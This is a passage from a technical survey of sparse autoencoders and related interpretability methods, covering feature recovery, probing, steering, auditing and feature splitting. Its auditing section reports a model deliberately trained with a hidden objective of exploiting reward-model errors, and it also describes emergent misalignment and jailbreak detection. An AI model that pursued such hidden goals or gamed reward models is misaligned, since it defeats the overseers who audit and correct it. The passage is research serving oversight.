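In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector out of 16 and the rarest in about one out of 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Much of the gap between explained variance and feature recovery comes from the skewed frequencies. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct the vectors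 well by capturing these features accurately and approximating the rest.

The test is arguably harder than recovering features from a real layer. By the compressed-sensing limit mentioned earlier, recovering $k$ active features out of $M$ takes on the order of $k \ln(M/k)$ dimensions, which is about 102 for this data, and the data has only 100. For a Gemma 2 2B layer with 73,728 features and 160 active at once, the same formula gives about 980, well below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. This assumes that the layer has roughly as many features as the autoencoder has latents, which nobody knows. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions were learnable, so crowding alone can't explain why the other three did worse.

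If the result carries over to language models, a dictionary with good reconstruction may represent common features roughly correctly but get most rare ones wrong. That would be a serious problem for anyone using SAEs to look for rare but dangerous behaviour. The choice of variant would also be harder, because TopK did best here, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK usually match or beat it on reconstruction.

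### SAEs with random parts

The same group then trained partly random SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown. The "Frozen Decoder" version keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value and trains only the rest. The "Frozen Encoder" version keeps the random encoder weights, which determine the direction each latent responds to, and trains only each latent's threshold and decoder direction. The "Soft-Frozen Decoder" version lets decoder directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with the starting direction at or above 0.8. This last version was based on the observation that the training loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early, while their decoder directions are still close to where they began.

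Korznikov and colleagues trained all of them on layer 12 with the same data and settings as ordinary SAEs, and compared them on four common measures:

| Measure | What it tests | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | Accuracy of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
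| Causal editing | Whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The fully trained SAEs did slightly better on three measures. Soft-Frozen versions of the newer SAEs explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE. The group also ran experiments on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama-3-8B.

"Random" is a generous description of the Soft-Frozen Decoder, however. If $\mathbf{d}_0$ is the starting direction, the constraint allows any direction of the form

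$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and can be any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random starting direction. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with practically any feature, compared with about 0.02 for two unrelated directions. Training has plenty of freedom to find real structure within that limit.

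The fully frozen versions don't have this loophole, and the group describes them as competitive too. But each version still trains either the encoder or the decoder. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn to fire on a sensible set of passages. The interpretability score depends only on those passages, so a latent could score well while adding a meaningless direction to the reconstruction. With a frozen encoder, a random direction with a high threshold probably picks out a small group of similar tokens, much like the latents of untrained networks.

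Although the experiment doesn't establish that fully trained SAEs have learned nothing, its conclusion about the measures is hard to dispute. If random parts lower a sparse probing score by only 0.03, a 0.01 gain from a new SAE variant doesn't show that the variant is closer to the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues propose their frozen versions as a baseline that future SAEs should clearly beat.

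### Circuits made of neurons

The alternative to an SAE that takes the least compute is to use the network's existing neurons. Arora and colleagues compared the two for circuit tracing, which looks for the small set of internal units responsible for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the measure $m$ is the difference between the two logits.

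To find the circuit, they compared "The parents" with "The parent" and gave each unit a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v \,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is how much the unit's activation changes between the two inputs, and the derivative estimates how much this affects the choice of verb. They kept the units with the highest scores and set all others to their average activation. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference survives:

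$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result when every unit is set to its average. They also ran the test in reverse, averaging only the circuit, to check that the preference disappeared.

Earlier work had concluded that circuits made of neurons are much larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues found two reasons for this. First, the earlier comparisons used the MLP output, whose coordinates are mixtures of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the result depended on the method for calculating the derivative. With Integrated Gradients, a common method that averages over several steps between the two inputs, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE latents. The gap closed with RelP, which freezes the model's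 non-linear steps at their current values and needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, with each neuron counted separately at every token position.

The SAEs came from *Llama Scope* and were fairly narrow, with eight latents per dimension. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and the test sentences follow fixed templates. But the group reached similar conclusions when they repeated the comparison without matched sentence pairs, and on Gemma 2. In a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small sets of neurons that represent the step from city to state, and could change the answer by steering them.

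If this holds more widely, sparsity is no longer a reason to train SAEs for tracing circuits through MLPs. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. SAEs would be worth training for this purpose only if their latents were easier to understand than neurons, since a circuit of 200 neurons isn't much use if nobody can say what the neurons do.

### The claim that most neurons have one job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argued that people can say what most neurons do. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Chris Olah on the InceptionV1 neurons that helped make the original case for superposition. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

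One proposed alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect new patterns during training, each a natural extension of the last. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Unlike superposition, recursive generalization groups related things together, so a small network might have one neuron for all cars where a larger one has several for particular kinds.

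Cammarata reinterprets the best-known evidence accordingly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now interprets neuron 4e:55, known for responding to cat faces and car fronts, as a detector of V-shaped contours that also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. He also rejects the evidence from a circuit that appears to spread a car feature over dog neurons, because he found nothing in later layers that uses the combination. After retraining InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, but the same size and data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easily interpretable, up from almost none.

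For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and what counts as one thing.

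Many readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his Substack, thezvi, the two figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the 90% counts poles rather than neurons, so a neuron that fires positively for one thing and negatively for something unrelated would count as two poles with one job each. The 2023 project also used a more demanding test, which was whether an automatic explanation could predict a neuron's activations rather than whether a pole has one main job.

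Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, with current AI tools, now judges about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The earlier figure for the same model was 1.7%. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so nearly all of the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard, though the figures don't show how much comes from each.

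### Objections and follow-up work

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he objects that its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and he thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any list, and the description "V-shaped contour" came after years of looking at the same images. A fair test would use the description to predict what else activates the neuron.

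Nanda also told reporters, according to the Hindustan Times, that explaining part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, and that neurons may do things together that their separate descriptions don't reveal. This problem would remain even if the descriptions were good, and it applies to SAE latents too.

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and does test predictions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents wrote descriptions of the model's neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is the easy version of the detection test because the comparison text is random. In a harder test, the group removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had predicted from the description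 alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This figure applies to strong activations, which the group found to be both the most important and the easiest to describe.

Tigges and colleagues also report that most neurons have either a single computational role or one role that is far more important than the others. They group a neuron's activations by which other neurons drive it and which ones use its output, so activations on passages about different subjects can count as the same role. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so the essay's title overstates their position.

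Their evidence for sparsity is that setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models, with mixed results. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises, and the largest model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

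Replying on LessWrong in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. Descriptions based on ordinary text may leave out what a neuron does in rare situations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached conclusions similar to Cammarata's by studying neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whenever it fires, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that stood for two unrelated things might be expected to add both each time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The text that activates this neuron covers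 two unrelated subjects, but its output has one simple function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons also steer models about as well as trained methods do.

If Cammarata is right, SAEs on MLPs lose their main justification, because there is little to untangle. The case for SAEs on the residual stream is harder to dismiss, since the stream has no neurons of its own. It can be described as the sum of what all earlier neurons have added to it, but that sum has many terms. Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers, so a share of 21.5% means about 4,600 per layer for every token. Halfway through the model, this adds up to more than 140,000 contributions, not counting those from attention. An SAE from *Gemma Scope 2* describes the same vector, with some error, using at most about 150 latents.

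## How well the features work in practice

To find out whether SAE latents are useful, researchers have tried them on tasks that other methods can also do. Most of these tasks fall into four groups: detecting a known property of a text, steering a model's output, finding out what a model has learned to do, and analysing collections of text.

### Detecting a known property

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples, for instance to tell whether a prompt asks for something harmful. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, while an SAE probe runs the vector through the encoder and uses only a few of the resulting latents. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

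Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or text written by ChatGPT. They took the activation vector at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and encoded it with SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. For each task they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

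Their comparison imitates someone who tries several methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and would do slightly worse on new data, on average, than if SAE probes had not been an option. The group also found no average improvement with very few examples, with one class much rarer than the other, or with many wrong labels, although they had expected SAEs to help more in these difficult conditions.

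The SAE probes often performed worse on unfamiliar text, too. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent did respond to its subject in several languages, but one latent's success is little evidence of how general the others are.

Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a small advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, Anthropic's baseline used the highest value of each raw coordinate, which works poorly because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. The win rate fell to 8.7% against a baseline that learned which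 tokens to attend to, so most of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test data came from different sources than the training data and used different jailbreaks, but a linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.999. The best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy on the new data than the linear probe did.

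Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the true activations. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. After this and other negative results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected that these experiments rely on the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. They may not, in which case even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better sparse probes. Smith and colleagues had also come to doubt this assumption. The objection is a good one if the question is whether SAEs find a model's own features, but a linear probe is still the better choice for anyone who needs a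 detector, because it takes less work and performs better.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a case where probes on SAE latents did beat probes on raw activations. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents and remove them before further processing. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on made-up messages, but the detector had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and a classifier uses the SAE latents at layer 12 to label every token. On real messages, this classifier caught more of the personal data than any of the raw-activation probes, and Rakuten put it into use.

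Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result may differ from earlier ones. The change from made-up to real messages may be larger than the changes others tested, and much of the text is in Japanese, which the model handles less well. Goodfire's dictionary is also fairly narrow, with eight latents per dimension. In a separate comparison using only English data, the ordinary probes did better.

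The best competitor was again a supervised model, DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when finding half of the item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because adding another one to a model that is already running costs almost nothing. It also estimates that its detector is 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting a large model that performs comparably. Both advantages apply equally to ordinary probes. The figures come from the companies that built the detector, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

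### Steering a model's output

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers clamp a latent to a chosen value, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, or add the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Early results were encouraging but uneven. In 2024 Conmy and Nanda found that a latent for anger steered GPT-2 XL better than an existing steering vector did, but their results for weddings were mixed.

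Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison much larger. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer from the labels that Neuronpedia gives to *Gemma Scope* latents. The model had to answer ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

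$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer that gets 0 on any of the three criteria gets 0 overall, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. *AxBench* also tests whether each method can detect the concept in a text. The scores below are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
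| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

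The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers failed completely on one or more of the three criteria. Difference in means, a simple method, beat the SAEs with only 144 examples per concept. It averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction.

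Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. The detection results support this explanation. When the researchers ignored the labels and used the examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the deficit therefore came from choosing the wrong latent, though the improved result is still no better than counting words. Steering did not improve, so a latent that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

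Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs can do much better. They measured how well the activity of each of about 131,000 latents matched the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They discarded tags with few posts and latents that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag per forum. For several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting remained better.

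The main change was the choice of concepts. *AxBench* starts with a concept and needs a latent for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen search for concepts that have a well-matched latent. Their tags, such as "baseball", are also simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher, but the comparison uses its score on the old concepts. The result shows that some latents steer well and that people can find them in advance, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept somebody needs.

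Several other changes probably mattered less. Jørgensen and Hansen used much sparser SAEs, but denser ones did about as well. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. They present this as a difference from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues report doing the same for every concept. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement isn't only due to easier labels. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products.

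*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that predict a model's mistakes can also be used to correct them, using multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and the SAEs from *Gemma Scope 2*. Latents could predict whether a model would answer wrongly, but many were tracking the format, the topic or the letter of the answer. The researchers filtered these out by varying the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Changing one of the remaining latents shifted the model's preference more than changing a random one, and turned more wrong answers into right ones. But such corrections were rare, and the same change could push the model towards the correct answer in one format and away from it in another.

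### Finding out what a model has learned to do

Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already named, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In March 2025 Anthropic published a test of this situation. Its researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward models, the networks that scored its answers during training, and so get higher scores. Four teams investigated the model without being told about the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

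The successful teams had access to SAEs, which is why the audit is often cited in their favour, but searching the training data by meaning, without any SAE, also worked well. Marks, who worked on the audit, concluded that people can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realised. SAEs are still useful in practice when an auditor can't see the training data, because they require only the model's activations.

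OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, also from 2025, is probably the best example of an SAE leading researchers to an explanation they had not thought to look for. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, tends to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared GPT-4o's latents before and after this kind of fine-tuning and examined those whose activity had increased most. One normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a "toxic persona" the model had learned from ordinary text.

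The same behaviour can be suppressed without an SAE. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a direction in an open model by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless answers, and removing that direction greatly reduced the misalignment. Both their method and OpenAI's required someone to notice the harmful answers first. The SAE also linked the behaviour to fictional villains, which a direction alone doesn't do.

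A newer competitor produces its explanations directly in English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic in 2026, has two parts. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes them, a verbalizer takes an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a short text, and a reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ point in nearly the same direction as the original:

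$$\max \; \cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \text{reconstructor}\big(\text{verbalizer}(\mathbf{h})\big)$$

The English text replaces an SAE's list of active latents (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026), so there is no dictionary to label afterwards. Because words are discrete, the gradient of the reconstruction error can't pass back through the text. The verbalizer is therefore trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different texts and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

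A text can be good enough to recover the vector and still contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that nothing in the training forces the explanations to be faithful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations, using a surrogate model to judge which explanation best fitted an activation. The model chose the true explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true explanation with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor who relied on such a score could easily accept a wrong detail. SAE labels can be wrong too, but an auditor can at least check a latent's activations on new text.

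NLAs are also slower than SAEs. An SAE encodes every token position in a single pass, while an NLA's verbalizer must write a new text for each position an auditor wants to examine. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study that examined only eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on audits that involved revealing knowledge a model had not stated, identifying whether a hint had misled it, and catching it silently making something up. Letting the NLA combine several layers and positions was one of the changes that improved the results. All scores rose early in training, but some audit scores fell with further training.

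### Analysing collections of text

SAEs can also be used to study data rather than models. Smith and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests for their probes from two existing collections. One of the latents that best separated the two responded to question marks, which led them to discover that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and similar differences before comparing their probes. The correction also helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed.

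Kantamneni and colleagues found another example in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar repeatedly fired on sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of them were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels did, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels.

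Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to make two discoveries for which a simpler method might have been enough. The first was that some of the CoLA labels were wrong. They later found that the sentences on which an ordinary probe contradicted the labels were also mostly ungrammatical. The second was that ChatGPT's texts in one collection tended to end with a full stop, while the human texts tended to end with a space. Running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it fired most strongly also pointed to punctuation.

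HypotheSAEs, a method that Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues published in 2025, uses SAEs to generate hypotheses about how text relates to an outcome, such as why some headlines get more clicks. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are vectors that each represent a whole headline, and selects the latents that best predict the number of clicks. A language model then describes each of these latents in words, and the descriptions become hypotheses to test on new headlines. On real data, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as its competitors, and it used at most a tenth of the compute of recent methods that rely on language models throughout. The hypotheses describe correlations, so an editor would need an experiment to find out whether changing a headline's wording causes more clicks.

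Latents can also help users search a collection of texts. Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues reported in December 2025 that SAEs beat ordinary embeddings at finding texts with a given property, such as tone. Ordinary embeddings mix tone with topic, so a search for sarcastic reviews may return reviews of similar products. With an SAE, a user can keep the latents about tone and ignore the rest.

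### Whether better scores predict better use

Researchers mostly compare new SAE variants on sparsity and reconstruction. *SAEBench* evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including practical tasks, and found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results in applications. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, did slightly worse on those two measures but were considerably better at separating concepts.

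Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight variants from 2023 and 2024 on their own tasks and found that newer variants did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they suggest that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Smith and colleagues recommend spending less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding why SAEs fail in applications.

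It would be natural to expect interpretability scores to do better as a guide. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score from *SAEBench*'s detection test and a steering score from the *AxBench* procedure. They then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better:

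$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was about 0.30. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs and worse in 35%, so choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability would be only a little better than choosing at random.

The relationship also depended on sparsity. It was fairly strong, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents, but it disappeared or turned slightly negative among those with 520 or 820. Few people would use such dense SAEs, so the overall figure may be too pessimistic for typical ones. Each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the estimates are rough.

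To find latents that steer well, Wang and colleagues then amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting the latents with the largest changes raised steering scores by about 52% on average, compared with the best earlier selection method. Among SAEs that used only these latents, interpretability no longer predicted steering. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a clear latent steers better or worse than an unclear one in the same dictionary. But the results do suggest selecting latents for steering by their effect on the output.

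### Known and unknown concepts

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues proposed in 2025 that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts and less good for acting on known ones. This distinction explains many of these results. Once someone can name a concept, they can usually collect examples of it and use a probe or a difference in means to find a direction that fits them. An SAE isn't trained on those examples, so it can only do as well if its dictionary happens to contain a suitable latent. When no one has named the concept, there are no examples to train on, and a large dictionary of candidates becomes much more useful.

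The proposal fits the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, where supervised methods did better than sparse autoencoders on most known concepts. It also fits the persona latent and the faulty labels in CoLA. Rakuten's detector is an exception because it acts on known concepts and beat ordinary probes, although a fine-tuned model did at least as well.

The evidence for discovery is weaker than it looks. One test on known concepts covers 113 tasks and the other covers hundreds of concepts, and both count every failure. But most of the evidence for discovery consists of individual successes, and nobody knows how many problems the same SAEs missed. HypotheSAEs is a partial exception because its developers compared it with other methods, but it studies text collections, not the behaviour of a model. Simpler methods have also reproduced several of the discoveries once researchers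 knew what to look for. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making one, so this doesn't prove that the simpler methods would have made the discoveries first. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs worth keeping for investigating mysterious failures, and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

Marks thinks the proposal leaves out an important case, in which people know the concept but can't get data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier had to predict people's professions from short biographies, but the training data linked profession closely to gender. Marks and his colleagues looked through the latents that the classifier depended on and removed those related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. He thinks interpretability is more valuable in cases like this than for discovering unexpected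 problems, which he estimates makes up perhaps 35% of its value. However, the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the biographies also removed much of the bias. Marks takes this as a sign that the task was too easy, and is now less confident that his method will work on harder ones.

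## Why one layer does not yield one fixed set of features

Whether a dictionary contains a latent for a given concept depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the layer. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different latents because they have different widths or sparsity levels, or merely because their training started from different random weights.

If a layer had one true list of features, a good SAE should find it regardless of its settings. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it breaks down into simpler ones). They compared dictionaries of different widths to test whether SAEs come close to finding such a list.

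### What changes with width

In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a narrow dictionary had a single latent for base64 text. A wider dictionary for the same layer had three. One responded to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters. This replacement of one latent by several more specific ones is called feature splitting. Both dictionaries are valid descriptions of the same text, but the narrow one is coarser.

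Leask and colleagues tested whether wider SAEs only split the features of narrower ones, in which case a narrow SAE would be a fair summary of a wide one. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. Their method, stitching, copies a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent contributes something the narrow SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the narrow SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. A reconstruction latent has to replace the related latents in the narrow SAE rather than be added alongside them.

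Sorting the latents by decoder direction avoids testing every combination, which would take too long. On GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the narrowest SAE have a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. The narrowest SAE's squared error is 0.77 higher than the wider one's where this latent is active and 0.48 higher elsewhere, so the narrowest SAE was missing information. Error was also still falling at the widest setting, from 1.21 at 49,152 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

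Wider dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while one with nine can have a latent for each combination and activate only "blue square". Training favours the second description when the dictionary has enough latents, because it is sparser. However, it contains no new information and obscures the fact that colour and shape are separate.

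To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, treating 49,152 directions as activation vectors. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's parts and had it choose the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE, so the wide dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of latents from a narrow one.

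The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that latents in wide SAEs aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found for the Einstein latent leave out much of that latent. A direction that overlaps with "scientist" may still belong to a single feature, since related features can cluster, as they did in Prieto and colleagues' small network. A meta-SAE would pick up the overlap even if the model always handles Einstein as one unit.

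### Absorption

Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the resulting latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter in either case can use both latents.

The main finding in *A is for Absorption* is that a latent can fail to fire on some tokens that have the feature it seems to track. In a *Gemma Scope* SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe finds the first letter in the token's activation vector. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

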